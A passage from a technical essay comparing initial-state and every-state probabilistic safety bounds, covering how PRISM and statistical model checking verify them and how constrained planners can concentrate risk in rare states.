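A verifier can thus establish a claim about nearly all histories by bounding only the risk at the start. With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that starting risk over N + T steps must be at most 0.00001.

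Passing the test proves the formula, but the test can be very conservative, so a system may fail it and still satisfy the formula. In the original four-state system, where n is final, the starting risk is 0.0005 for any period of two steps or more. With p = 0.001, the test certifies only δ = 0.5, although the formula holds with δ = 0.001. The gap is large because the risk at r is 500 times the ceiling, while the inequality must also cover systems with the same starting risk that exceed the ceiling only slightly but far more often.

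Requiring a bound at every *time* is also weaker than requiring it at every *state*. Wang, Jing and colleagues guarantee that, at every time, the expected probability of staying safe over the window is at least 1 − ε, with the expectation taken over all the states the system might be in. The original four-state system meets this condition with ε = 0.001, because its average ten-step risk is 0.0005 at every step. But one run in a thousand passes through a state where the risk is 0.5.

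### Harm after the deadline

The initial-state bound does not limit the probability of harm after step T. Suppose a battery is certain to catch fire on its 366th day and not before. The probability of a fire within 365 days is zero, so the battery meets an initial-state bound with T = 365 days for every p, including p = 0.

This battery fails the every-state bound after a single day. On day 1 the window covers days 2 to 366, so the risk is 1. The fire was certain from the start, and the risk rose only because the window moved far enough to include it.

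The rolling window is essential here. A weaker requirement would be that, at every reachable state, the risk up to the *original* deadline is at most p. The battery meets that requirement on each of its 365 days.

One could also lengthen T in the initial-state bound. Setting T to two years would catch this battery but miss one that burns on day 731. A longer T may be good enough for a product with a definite service life. If owners scrap every battery after 365 days, the model should include the scrapping, and then the battery meets both bounds because no run reaches the fire.

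Without a deadline, harm can't be postponed until after it, but the resulting requirement is often impossible to meet. The breakdown machine will eventually break down with probability 1, however small its risk per step. Ramponi and colleagues similarly observe that random disturbances will almost surely push a control system out of any bounded region at some time during an infinite run.

### Risk that adds up

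The every-state bound has a weakness of its own over long runs. From any harmless state, the system survives the next T steps with probability at least 1 − p. If it survives, it is again in a state that meets the bound, so it survives the following T steps with probability at least 1 − p. Over k windows in a row, the probability of survival is at least (1 − p)^k, and the probability of harm is at most

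1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001, this comes to about 1% for ten windows, 9.5% for a hundred, 63% for a thousand and 99.3% for five thousand. If a window lasts ten minutes, a thousand windows take just under a week. So a system can keep the probability of harm per window at or below one in a thousand from every reachable state and still be more likely than not to cause harm within a week.

These figures are upper limits, and some systems' risk is lower. The total risk of the improved four-state system, in which r leads to harm with probability 0.0005, never exceeds 0.0000005 because the system settles in n. But the breakdown machine comes very close to the limits, with a 63% probability of breaking down within 10,000 steps, or a thousand windows. In effect, the every-state bound limits the rate of harm, so a system that meets it with p = 0.001 survives at least 999 full windows on average.

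*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an extreme case. A controller tries to keep a number between −1 and 1, but at each step a random disturbance from the standard bell curve is added to the value it chooses. Even with the best choice, which is always 0, the number lands outside the range more than 30% of the time. After ten steps, the probability of at least one failure is about 98%.

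The same authors describe a standard bound on the risk over K steps that shows how small average losses of safety add up. It applies the maximal inequality to a measure of safety, such as the distance to an obstacle, instead of the exact risk. Let h be this measure, where h never exceeds B and a negative value means the system is unsafe. If h falls by at most c per step on average, the probability of becoming unsafe within K steps is at most 1 − (h(x0) − cK)/B, where x0 is the starting state. With B = 1, a starting value of 0.9 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 20% after 1,000 steps. After 9,000 steps it reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

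A designer can limit the total probability of harm by dividing an allowed total among the windows. By the union bound, the probability of harm in at least one window is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate windows. To keep the total within 0.001 over a thousand windows, it is enough to limit each window to 10⁻⁶.

Some recent shields, components that restrict an agent's actions to keep it safe, apply this approach to single steps. *RECREG* (2026) bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state by the sum of the allowances for each step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) offers two ways to set these allowances. One splits a total of ε equally over a known number of steps. The other uses allowances that shrink over time, such as ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, so their sum never exceeds ε however long the run.

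Shrinking allowances make an unlimited guarantee possible, but only for a system that can keep getting safer. The breakdown machine has the same risk at every step, so it eventually exceeds any shrinking allowance.

### What follows from what

In this table, (p, T) after the name of a bound gives its ceiling and its number of steps.

| If a system satisfies | then it also satisfies | but it may still |
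|---|---|---|
| Every-state bound (p, T) | Initial-state bound (p, T), and a risk of at most 1 − (1 − p)^k over k windows | come to harm almost surely in the long run |
| Initial-state bound (p, T) | Remaining risk of at most p/π in a state that it occupies with probability π at some step up to T, and a chance of at most p/q that the remaining risk ever reaches q | have a risk of 1 in rare states, or cause harm for certain at step T + 1 |
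| f_{T+m}(s0) ≤ π × p | T-step risk of at most p in every state that it occupies with probability π or more at some step up to m | exceed p in rarer states |
| f_{N+T}(s0) ≤ δ × p | Intermediate formula for the first N steps | be extremely dangerous on the exceptional runs |
| Every-state bound (p/k, T) | Initial-state bound (p, kT) | exceed a total of p after kT steps |

### In defence of the average

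An engineer might reply that the initial-state figure is correct. The four-state system does cause harm in 0.05% of runs, and that figure includes the danger at r, with the 0.5 probability of harm from r weighted by the 0.001 probability of reaching it.

The engineer is right, and for some decisions the average is the better guide. Suppose a buyer must choose between the four-state system and the breakdown machine for a ten-step job, and nobody can intervene once it starts. With p = 0.001, the four-state system fails the every-state bound and the machine passes. But the machine is about twice as likely to cause harm, with a probability of 0.0009996 compared with 0.0005. If the two harms are equally bad, the buyer should choose the four-state system.

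Hospitals use averages in the same way. One of the datasets that Foo and Chang analyse covers 2,359 admissions to intensive care, of which 8.6% ended in death in hospital. A manager planning next year's services, before any patients have arrived, can reasonably use the 8.6%. A doctor at the bedside has the patient's blood pressure and laboratory results, and needs the risk given those results. Foo and Chang stress that population statistics help estimate that risk but can't replace it when a doctor is deciding how to treat a particular patient.

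The initial-state figure is misleading only if someone reads it as the probability of harm from the current state. When an operator has just seen the system enter r, the probability of harm from the start is still at most 0.001, but the operator now needs to know the probability of harm from r.

A fishery model by Ramponi and colleagues shows what such an operator could lose. The requirement is that fish stocks recover to a target level within five time steps with a probability of at least 90%. A rule that reduces the catch in proportion when the stock is low meets this requirement from about 65 units upwards, while stopping all fishing meets it from about 45 upwards. A fishery that starts at 80 units can adopt the proportional rule and meet the requirement. If bad luck then reduces the stock to 60, that rule no longer meets the requirement, but stopping fishing would. Managers who kept quoting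 the probability calculated at the start would miss the chance to stop fishing.

Someone who uses averages well wouldn't make this mistake. Foo and Chang derive a rule for when to treat a patient, which also applies to halting a machine if halting reliably prevents the harm. If an unnecessary halt has a loss of 1 and a harm has a loss of 99, the rule is to halt when the risk exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The risk is 0.05% at the start of the four-state system, so it makes sense to let it run, and 50% at r, so it makes sense to halt there.

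A designer who minimises the average loss, measured from the start, arrives at the same plan. Without a halt at r, the average loss is 0.0005 × 99, or about 0.05 per run. With a halt at r, only unnecessary halts cause a loss, and the average drops to 0.001 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.0005. Minimising the average therefore already prevents the harm at r wherever somebody can act there.

A ceiling on the average gives no such incentive. The four-state system's average is 0.0005, which is within its limit of 0.001 even without the halt, so a designer who only has to comply can leave r as it is. Under this ceiling, a planner that benefits from taking risks can also deliberately concentrate them in rare states.

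## How is each bound checked on a model?

The averaging rule that links the risk at one state to the risks at its successors can also serve as an algorithm. A checker that has the whole Markov chain starts with no steps left, where f_0 is 1 at the harm state and 0 everywhere else. It then works backwards, using the rule to compute f_k at every harmless state from f_{k−1}, while the harm state keeps its value of 1. For the four-state example, the first rounds give these values:

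| Steps left | s0 | r | n | harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the first round, r's value becomes 0.5, half of the harm state's value. The start has no direct transition to harm, so its value stays at 0 until the second round, when it becomes 0.0005, a thousandth of r's value. The values don't change after that, so the row for ten steps is the same as the row for two.

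The last row is enough to check both bounds. For the initial-state bound, the checker compares the entry for s0 with p. For the every-state bound, it compares every entry except the one for harm with p. On a chain with a million reachable states, ten transitions from each and T = 1,000, the recursion takes about ten billion multiplications, and the every-state check adds a million comparisons.

A checker can also work forwards. It places all the probability at s0, spreads it over the successors T times, and reads off the share that has reached harm. This gives f_T(s0) but not the risk from any other state, so checking the bound at every state would require repeating the calculation from each one.

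Checking every state can take significantly more computation than checking only the initial state, because f_T(s0) depends only on states within T steps of the start. Suppose a machine's state includes a wear counter that rises by one per step from 0 to a million. With T = 10, the initial-state check involves only counter values from 0 to 10, while the every-state check involves all of them.

### What PRISM computes and what it reports

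According to PRISM's *Property Specification*, the program usually has to compute a property's value for all states, but by default it reports a single value, typically the one for the initial state. Someone who enters the following line for the four-state example gets the answer "true":

P<=0.001 [ F<=10 "harm" ]

PRISM has by then also worked out that the risk at r is 0.5, but a user who reads only the default output never sees that number. To see it, the user has to add a filter, which tells PRISM which states to include and how to combine their values. A "forall" filter gives the every-state check:

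filter(forall, P<=0.001 [ F<=10 "harm" ], !"harm")

The last part restricts the check to states without the label *harm*, so it does the job of the guard in the nested formula. The answer is now "false". A "max" filter gives the worst risk instead of a verdict:

filter(max, P=? [ F<=10 "harm" ], !"harm")

This returns 0.5, which is more informative than "false", since "false" would also be the result for 0.0011. An "argmax" filter inside a "print" filter lists the states with the highest risk, here only r, although the manual advises caution because the computed values may be approximate. The "avg" filter is misleading here because it gives every state equal weight. Over the three harmless states it returns about 0.17, which is the risk for a system that starts in one of the three at random, and neither bound concerns such a system.

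The default used to be different. As PRISM's FAQ explains, older versions reported whether a property with a bound was true in *all* states. The same line of text was therefore once an every-state check and is now an initial-state check. Users of the older versions wrote the guard as an implication:

!"harm" => P<=0.001 [ F<=10 "harm" ]

For the four-state example, this line is false under the old default and true under the new one. An old property file can also produce a misleading "true". The manual gives the example "ready" => P>=1 [ F "done" ], which requires the system to finish with probability 1 from every state labelled "ready". If the initial state lacks that label, the present version returns "true" whether or not the system ever finishes, because an implication with a false left-hand side is true. Wrapping each line of an old file in a "forall" filter avoids these problems.

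The result also depends on which states the modeller declares to be initial. If a model has several initial states, PRISM by default returns "true" only if the bound holds from all of them. Declaring every harmless reachable state initial would therefore turn the default check into the every-state check.

PRISM doesn't offer the stronger check for some kinds of model. Its "stochastic games" and "digital clocks" engines, which handle models with real-valued clocks, don't accept one P operator inside another. For models in which the agent can't see the full state, PRISM computes probabilities only from a single state.

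### When the model still contains choices

In an MDP, the checker replaces the average by the worst average over the available actions:

g_k(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × g_{k−1}(s′)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and g_T(s) is the highest T-step risk any policy can produce from s. In PRISM, an upper bound on a probability is true only if it holds for all policies, so checking it requires this maximum.

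In a nested formula, this rule applies to each P separately. The inner P≤p[F≤T harm] is true at a state if the risk is at most p even under the most dangerous behaviour from there. The result doesn't depend on how the agent reached that state or what its policy would do next.

Suppose the household agent is locked out at r. It can use a spare key, in which case the pan causes a fire with probability 0.0005, or wait for a locksmith, in which case the probability of a fire from the pan is 0.5. The agent's policy is to always use the key.

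| | Risk at r | Risk at s0 | Every-state bound, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP, over all policies | 0.5 | 0.0005 | fails |
| Chain under the agent's policy | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 | holds |

The failure on the MDP correctly shows that not *every* policy meets the every-state bound. If some reachable state has a worst-case risk above p, a policy that heads for that state and then behaves as badly as possible violates the bound. If there is no such state, every policy meets it.

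That answer is far too pessimistic for the agent with the spare key. The check counts dangers that the agent would never choose and includes states that only some other policy would reach. To check this agent, a certifier has to run the ordinary recursion on the Markov chain that the agent's policy produces.

Treating each P separately is more seriously misleading when someone wants to know whether a good policy *exists*. A policy that visits only states where the inner formula is true must avoid every state where a bad choice would be dangerous. No policy in the example does this, since any policy can reach r by bad luck, yet the policy of using the key meets the bound. The check should instead determine whether one policy can satisfy the whole formula, which standard model checking doesn't do.

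### When the risks are only approximate

The recursion for a finite T is exact on a finite chain, apart from rounding. If the state includes positions or speeds, a program usually has to replace the continuous space with a grid. For the grid methods that Tkachev and Abate build on, the error in a T-step probability is at most λT, where λ depends on how fine the grid is.

This is a problem when the ceiling is low. With λ = 0.00001 and p = 0.001, the error for ten steps is at most 0.0001, so only states with an estimated risk between 0.0009 and 0.0011 are undecided. For a hundred steps, the error can be as large as p, so a state is certain to pass only if its estimated risk is zero.

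This affects the initial-state bound only if s0 falls in the undecided band, but it can affect the every-state bound if any reachable state falls there. If the risk varies continuously over the state space and is above the ceiling in some states and below it in others, some states are always too close to the ceiling to classify.

This is why Tkachev and Abate use two sets, a smaller one of states that certainly pass the inner test and a larger one that also includes states that might. A run is at least as likely to stay inside the larger set as inside the smaller one, so the two sets give a lower and an upper limit for the outer probability. For deeper nesting, they repeat this at each level, from the innermost formula outwards.

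With δ = 0.01, the intermediate formula requires an outer probability of at least 0.99. If the estimated probability that a run stays within the smaller set (ignoring what happens after harm) is 0.995, with an error of at most 0.001, then the true probability is at least 0.994 and the formula holds. If the estimate is 0.98 for the smaller set and 0.995 for the larger, the check is inconclusive and needs a finer grid.

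For the strict every-state bound, where the outer probability must be exactly 1, the checker can often use the "max" filter, with a safety margin, instead of the outer estimate. If the highest estimated risk in any harmless cell is at most p minus the error, every harmless state passes, whether or not the system can reach it.

### Checking by simulation

Many models have too many states for a program to list, but the program can still simulate runs and count how many end in harm. The simulated runs may be unrepresentative by chance, so this method can't guarantee a correct answer, but it can bound the probability of a wrong one (Younes and Simmons, 2006, *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*).

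Simulation works well for the initial-state bound. PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* describes one method that computes a confidence interval from the sample. If the interval contains the threshold, PRISM gives no verdict. This method needs about 83,000 runs to estimate the four-state system's risk of 0.0005 to within 0.0002 at 99% confidence. A more conservative method, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the sample variance, needs about 66 million runs for the same precision.

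By default, all these runs begin at the initial state, and PRISM's simulator doesn't support filters. About 83 of the 83,000 runs would pass through r, and about half of those would end in harm. The data would include the harm that follows r, but the output is only one overall fraction. If the system entered r only once in a million runs, there would be a 92% chance that none of the 83,000 runs reached it. It would take about three million runs to have a 95% chance of reaching r at least once.

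Someone who already suspects r needs far fewer runs, because PRISM lets the user choose the state from which runs begin. Ten runs from r would be plenty. If the risk there were at most 0.001, the chance of five or more harms in ten runs would be below one in a trillion. So simulation can refute the every-state bound with a few runs once someone knows which state to test, but it doesn't help much with finding that state.

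Simulation also needs a definite policy. Given an MDP, PRISM displays a warning and picks each action at random with equal probability. The locked-out agent would then cause a fire in about 25% of the runs that reach r, compared with 50% in the worst case and 0.05% under its actual policy.

### Tests inside tests

To check a nested formula by simulation, a program must run one test inside another. It simulates a run from s0, and at each state on that run it starts a fresh batch of simulations to test whether the T-step risk there is at most p. These inner tests are sometimes wrong, which makes the outer test's data unreliable. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha calculate how much these errors affect the outer test in *On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems*.

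Let q be the true probability that a run passes at every state. Suppose the program marks a failing run as passing with probability at most α, and a passing run as failing with probability at most β. The proportion of runs marked as passing is then, on average, between (1 − β)q and q + (1 − q)α. If the formula requires q to be at least θ, and the outer test can distinguish proportions that differ from θ by more than a margin d, the guarantee applies only when q lies outside this range:

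(θ − d − α)/(1 − α) to (θ + d)/(1 − β)

With θ = 0.95 and d, α and β all at 0.01, the range runs from about 0.939 to 0.970. Perfect inner tests would narrow it to between 0.94 and 0.96. The overview *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) describes the resulting trade-off between the precision of the inner and outer tests.

For the every-state bound, θ is 1 and the top of the range is above 1. Every system that satisfies the bound has q = 1, so it falls inside the range, where the guarantee doesn't apply. This method can therefore support a claim that nearly all runs pass, but not a claim that all of them do.

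The inner level has a similar problem, because Sen and colleagues require every state's probability to differ from the threshold by more than a set margin, typically 0.01 in their experiments. If the inner formula requires survival with a probability of at least 0.999, that margin covers everything from 0.989 to 1, including every state that meets the ceiling. The margin therefore has to be well below p, which means each inner test needs many simulations. At 83,000 simulations per inner test, a thousand outer runs of a hundred states each would need 8.3 billion. Storing the result for each state avoids many of these simulations if runs revisit the same states, and Sen and colleagues report that such caching considerably reduced their own computation.

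The chance of error also grows with the length of a run. The program marks a passing run wrongly if it misjudges any one of the run's states, so holding each inner test's error to 0.0001 is enough to keep β at 0.01 over a hundred states.

A finite run also can't confirm an "always" property that has no deadline. PRISM cuts simulated runs off after 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if it still can't evaluate the property. Sen and colleagues found a way to handle such formulas, but it requires that any event the formula mentions either be impossible or have a probability above a certain level. For a model with four states and their usual settings, that level is about 1.5%. The four-state system enters r with probability 0.1%, so it doesn't meet this requirement. One can lower the level by running more or longer simulations, but deciding how far to lower it requires knowing how rare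 the dangerous states are.

The overview adds that the known results for nested formulas hold only for systems with the Markov property, where the future depends only on the present state. An inner test restarts the simulation from a state in the middle of a run, so the saved state must include anything from the past that affects the risk.

Later work keeps the same general structure. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) treats formulas without nesting as the base case and tests them on larger and larger samples until the chances of both kinds of error are low enough. Where the inner risk is easy to compute, a checker can avoid most of the difficulty by running the backward recursion once to label every state as passing or failing, then using simulation only to estimate how often runs enter a failing state.

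## How can a planner exploit a bound that is stated only at the start?

A checker tests whether a given policy meets the bound, whereas a planner searches many policies for the one that earns the most reward while meeting it. This search finds any freedom the bound leaves, and the initial-state bound leaves the most freedom in states that the system rarely enters.

The household agent gets locked out with a pan on the burner once in a thousand runs. Suppose it can either walk to a neighbour's house for the spare key or wait for the locksmith, which earns slightly more reward but carries a 50% chance of a fire. Because lockouts are so rare, the risk of a fire measured from the start is only 0.0005 if the agent's policy is to wait. Waiting is therefore the best policy under an initial-state bound with p = 0.001.

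The less likely a state is, the larger the risk a planner can take there without breaking the bound. The trade-off between risk and benefit stays the same, because the danger of waiting and the walk it saves both count for a thousandth of their size when measured from the start. A shortcut with a 50% chance of harm would break a bound of p = 0.001 if the agent took it routinely, but it fits if the agent takes it only in states that together come up in at most one run in 500. A planner that gains from very dangerous actions therefore has to keep them for unlikely states.

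The standard examples in the literature limit an expected cost, or the expected share of time in bad states, instead of a probability of harm. They still apply here, because if a run costs 1 when harm occurs within T steps and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is exactly the T-step risk f_T(s0). Where an example gives a share of time, one can replace it with a single chance of harm of the same size without changing the arithmetic.

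### Squander or save

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) describes a person who enters a lottery and wins with a small probability ε. If they lose, they decide whether to buy a yacht. If they win, they decide whether to squander the winnings or save them. Each choice fixes how much they enjoy life and what share of their time they spend broke. The plan should maximize enjoyment while keeping the expected share of time spent broke, calculated before the draw, at or below 0.3.

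A loser who buys the yacht is broke 40% of the time. Nearly everyone loses, so a plan that lets losers buy the yacht exceeds the limit. Losers who don't buy it are broke 20% of the time, a figure that follows from the formula that Chong and colleagues give for this case. If w is the winner's share of time spent broke, the limit requires:

ε × w + (1 − ε) × 0.2 ≤ 0.3

With ε = 0.01, the left-hand side is only 0.208 even if w is 1 and the winner stays broke forever. The limit therefore doesn't restrict the winner at all, and since squandering is more enjoyable, the optimal plan is to squander. Chong and colleagues state this result for every ε below 1/11. (By the inequality above, the winner is free up to ε = 1/8, so their figure is on the safe side.)

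The winner's freedom comes from the low odds of winning, not from being rich. If half of all people won, the same limit would allow a winner at most a 40% chance of being broke.

### A rover in a cave

The effect is extreme when branches are unlikely, but it can also appear on half of all runs. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a rover has to cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A brings a higher reward but may be rocky, and tunnel B is known to be clear. Driving over rocks damages the wheels, which incurs a cost of 10, and the expected cost must not exceed 5.

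The rover starts with a belief of 0.5 that tunnel A is rocky, then gets a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time. After the reading "rocky", the belief is 0.8 and the expected cost of tunnel A is 8. After "clear", the belief is 0.2 and the expected cost is 2. The two readings are equally likely, so a policy of entering tunnel A whatever the reading has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which equals the limit.

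That policy is optimal, yet on half of its runs the rover drives into a tunnel with an expected cost of 8, even though tunnel B would have kept it within the limit of 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". Dividing the costs by ten turns them into probabilities of damaged wheels. The limit is then 50%, and on those runs the rover enters a tunnel where the probability is 80%.

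Ho and colleagues accept that the policy is mathematically correct. It would suit the owner of a thousand rovers with a repair budget of 5 per rover, because money saved after clear readings pays for damage after rocky ones. It doesn't suit an owner who meant the bound to keep every rover out of tunnels with an expected cost above 5.

### When the start bound is too strict

The same averaging can also rule out an action that looks acceptable when the agent has to choose. The oldest of these examples is from *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996). From the starting state x, the system moves with probability 0.5 into a group of states that it never leaves, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. Otherwise it moves to a state y, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action a earns $10 per step with 5% of the time in bad states, and action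 b earns $20 per step with 10%. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

| Action at y | Reward per step after y | Share of bad time, judged from x | Share of bad time, judged from y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $10 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 | 0.05 |
| b | $20 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 | 0.1 |

Only action a is within the limit when the probability of harm is measured from x. But if the system had started at y, action b would also be within the limit, and would earn twice as much. The limit at the start rules out b because of a danger that the system has already avoided by the time it reaches y.

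A bound stated only at the start conflicts with Bellman's principle, which underlies most planning algorithms. Under this principle, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches, so an algorithm can find the best action at each state separately and combine the results. In Haviv's example, the best action at y depends on whether the system started there or came from x.

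The every-state bound also rules out action b, since x is one of the states it covers. No policy meets that bound here, because half of all runs end up in the group of states with 20% bad time, which is above 0.125.

### What the other branches leave over

One formula covers all these cases. Let L be the limit at the start, π the probability of reaching some later state, and c the average expected cost on the runs that go elsewhere. The cost at the start is an average over all the branches, so (if the system has incurred no cost on the way) the most that the limit allows at the later state is:

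(L − (1 − π) × c) / π

| Later state | L | π | c | Allowed at that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y in Haviv's example | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Rover after the reading "rocky" | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Lottery winner, ε = 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Locked-out household agent | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

If the other branches exceed the limit, as in Haviv's example, the later state must be far enough below it to bring the average down. If they are below the limit, the later state can exceed it, and by a large amount if π is small, because few runs reach that state. The lottery winner's allowance is 10.2, and a share of time can't be higher than 1, so the bound doesn't restrict the winner at all.

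Chong and colleagues use this adjusted limit to recover a form of Bellman's principle. They prove that, under their conditions for optimality, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from each state it reaches, provided the problem at that state uses the adjusted limit instead of the original one. In Haviv's example, the system, in their terms, "spends" 0.075 of the limit going from x to y. That leaves 0.05, and only action a stays within it.

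Their conditions also explain why a planner can ignore danger completely. Under them, the optimal policy applies a fixed penalty for time in bad states, and the penalty is the same in every state it reaches. In Haviv's example the penalty must be at least $2 for each percentage point of bad time, because action b earns $10 more than a and adds five points. But if the plan doesn't use up its limit, the penalty is zero. The plans for the lottery winner and the household agent both stay below their limits, so those planners incur no penalty for a lifetime without money or a fire.

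### Time consistency

Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, calls a planning problem time consistent if optimal decisions at each state "should not depend on scenarios which we already know cannot happen in the future". None of the examples meets this condition. At y, the system can no longer enter the group of states with 20% bad time, yet that group rules out action b. After the reading "rocky", the rover can no longer get the reading "clear", yet tunnel A is permissible because the rover would have had a low cost in that case.

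Shapiro's formal version of the condition requires that if a policy is optimal from one moment, the rest of it is still optimal from any later moment, for the problem as it stands then, whatever the planner has observed in between. Minimising the expected total loss meets this condition, so a planner that counts each fire as a fixed loss judges the spare key the same way at the start and on the porch. The inconsistency appears when the planner has a ceiling on expected harm instead of including that harm in what it minimises.

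Shapiro treats consistency as a further consideration, and says that an agent can still carry out an inconsistent policy. *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (Shapiro and Pichler, 2016) adds that the underlying principle, that one shouldn't later change a plan made at the first stage, is rather vague. It doesn't specify what the planner should optimise at the later stage. Haviv's planner has a reason to change its mind at y under the original limit of 0.125, but not under the adjusted limit of 0.05.

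Chow and Pavone (2015) argue in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* that risk limits assessed only at the initial stage, including the probability constraints they describe as popular in robotics, generally lead to "irrational" behaviour because the risk is never reassessed. One of their examples limits the variance of the total cost. The first-stage cost is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A sensible policy then incurs a cost of 10 in the second stage, so the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the planner has to choose another policy, which incurs a second-stage cost of 20 if the first-stage cost was 0, and 10 if it was 10. The total is then always 20 and the variance is 0, so the planner meets the limit by adding an unnecessary cost of 10 whenever the first-stage cost is 0.

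A limit on the probability of harm can't produce that absurdity, because extra harm on a lucky branch always raises the average probability. It also avoids another of Chow and Pavone's paradoxes, in which a plan judged by the average over a fixed fraction of the worst outcomes can be unacceptable at the start even though it is certain to look acceptable one stage later. With a probability limit and a fixed deadline, if the risk at every next state is at most p, the risk at the start is too. The limit still allows the problem in the cave, where a plan that is acceptable at the start can lead to an unacceptable state later.

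### Changing the plan midway

Whether replanning avoids the problem depends on which limit the new plan has to meet. A rover that replans after the reading "rocky" still enters tunnel A if it uses the adjusted limit of 8. If it uses the original limit of 5, it takes tunnel B instead, and no run continues with an expected cost of 8.

In Haviv's example, replanning has the opposite effect. A planner at x chooses a policy with action a. When it reaches y, it applies the limit of 0.125 afresh and switches to action b. Judged from x, the agent then spends 0.15 of its time in bad states, which breaks the limit that the first plan met.

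Replanning can also be wasteful. In a simplified version of the cave by Ho and colleagues, the rover can go around the tunnels at the outset, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 5. If it instead approaches the tunnels and enters tunnel A whatever the reading, it earns 12 at the same expected cost. A planner with a limit only at the start therefore chooses to approach. If it then replans after a "rocky" reading, it gives up the reward it approached for. In their simulations, a rover that replanned at every step earned 6.12 on average, compared with the 10 it could have earned by going around.

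### Making an unlikely branch with a coin

A planner that has no unlikely branch to exploit can create one by acting at random. Suppose a robot can take a safe route or a shortcut with a 50% chance of harm, and the bound is p = 0.001. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability 0.002 has a starting risk of 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, so it meets the initial-state bound. On average, the robot takes the shortcut in one run out of 500 and faces a 50% chance of harm, even though the circumstances of that run are the same as in the others.

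The every-state bound rules out this policy only if the robot passes through a state on the shortcut that already carries the 50% risk. If the harm comes on the step right after the robot's random choice, the only state to test is the one where it makes that choice. The risk there is 0.001, so the policy satisfies the bound.

Ho and colleagues point out that an optimal policy under an expected-cost limit may have to randomise between a policy that exceeds the limit and earns more, and one that stays within it and earns less. In one of their test problems, a planner with such a limit sent the rover through a tunnel 51% of the time even when it had observed that the tunnel was rocky. Banning random choices wouldn't fix the underlying problem, because the policy in the cave example makes none.

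### Changing the form of the constraint

According to Chong and colleagues' account of his paper, Haviv attributes the conflict with Bellman's principle to the form of the constraint. He proposes a sample-path constraint, which requires the share of time in bad states to stay within the limit on each run (strictly, with probability 1) instead of on average. Ross and Varadarajan (1989) had compared the two forms in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* and found them equivalent for some classes of problem but different in many others. A policy meets a sample-path constraint from the start exactly when it meets it from every state it can reach, so Haviv can say that his alternative avoids the conflict.

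The sample-path constraint stops the lottery winner from squandering, but it doesn't forbid all luxury. Chong and colleagues show this with a variant in which both winners and losers have the option of buying a yacht. The constraint still rules out the purchase for a loser but allows it for a winner, because a winner with a yacht stays within the limit. The difference between them now depends on what each can afford.

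But in Haviv's own example no policy satisfies the sample-path constraint, because half of the runs spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the agent does. Haviv noticed this but offered no solution. The remedy is even less useful for a single, permanent harm. Each run then has a cost of either 0 or 1, so requiring the cost to be at most 0.001 on every run forbids harm altogether.

Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what a decision can affect. At y, the agent cannot influence whether the system enters the group of states with 20% bad time, so they would put no limit on that group and apply the limit of 0.125 separately to what follows each of the two actions. Action b is then acceptable whether the system started at y or came from x.

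This is a fair way to judge the agent at y. It protects people exposed to the whole system less well, because the share of bad time from x rises to 0.15 and no limit counts the unavoidable part. If an earlier decision affects the chance of reaching a state where nothing helps, the limit on that decision has to include this danger, because no later decision is to blame for it and no later limit will count it.

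### Carrying the limit along

Another approach keeps a single limit but records how much of it is left. Chow and Pavone treat the current limit as part of the state. At each step, the planner picks an action and sets a new limit for every state that might come next. If the limit is on expected cost, the action's cost plus the average of the new limits must not exceed the current limit. The planner can then find the optimal policy by working backwards, as in ordinary planning.

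This bookkeeping makes the plan consistent but doesn't by itself make it safe. With a starting limit of 0.001, a planner can give the locked-out agent a limit of 1 and every other branch a limit of 0, because the average is still 0.001. The locked-out agent then waits on the porch for the locksmith and stays within its limit. Chow and Pavone also derive an explicit rule for setting the later limits and apply it to the squander-or-save problem.

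A planner can also apply the limit anew at each stage. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) does this with a limit on how far the system strays from a given set, averaged over the worst outcomes. This constraint is inconsistent over time when the risk is assessed from stage 0. Assessing the risk from the current stage makes the constraint consistent, and the strategy still satisfies it when someone evaluates the risk later. This approach resembles the every-state bound.

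Ho and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their setting is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state and has to act on a belief. In their *recursively constrained* version, the limit applies at every history h that the policy can produce:

W(h) + γ^t × V(h) ≤ L

Here W(h) is the cost already incurred over the history h, V(h) is the expected future cost, t is the number of steps taken, and γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less. Since the agent may not know exactly what has happened to it, W(h) adds up the expected cost of each past action, given what the agent knew when it acted.

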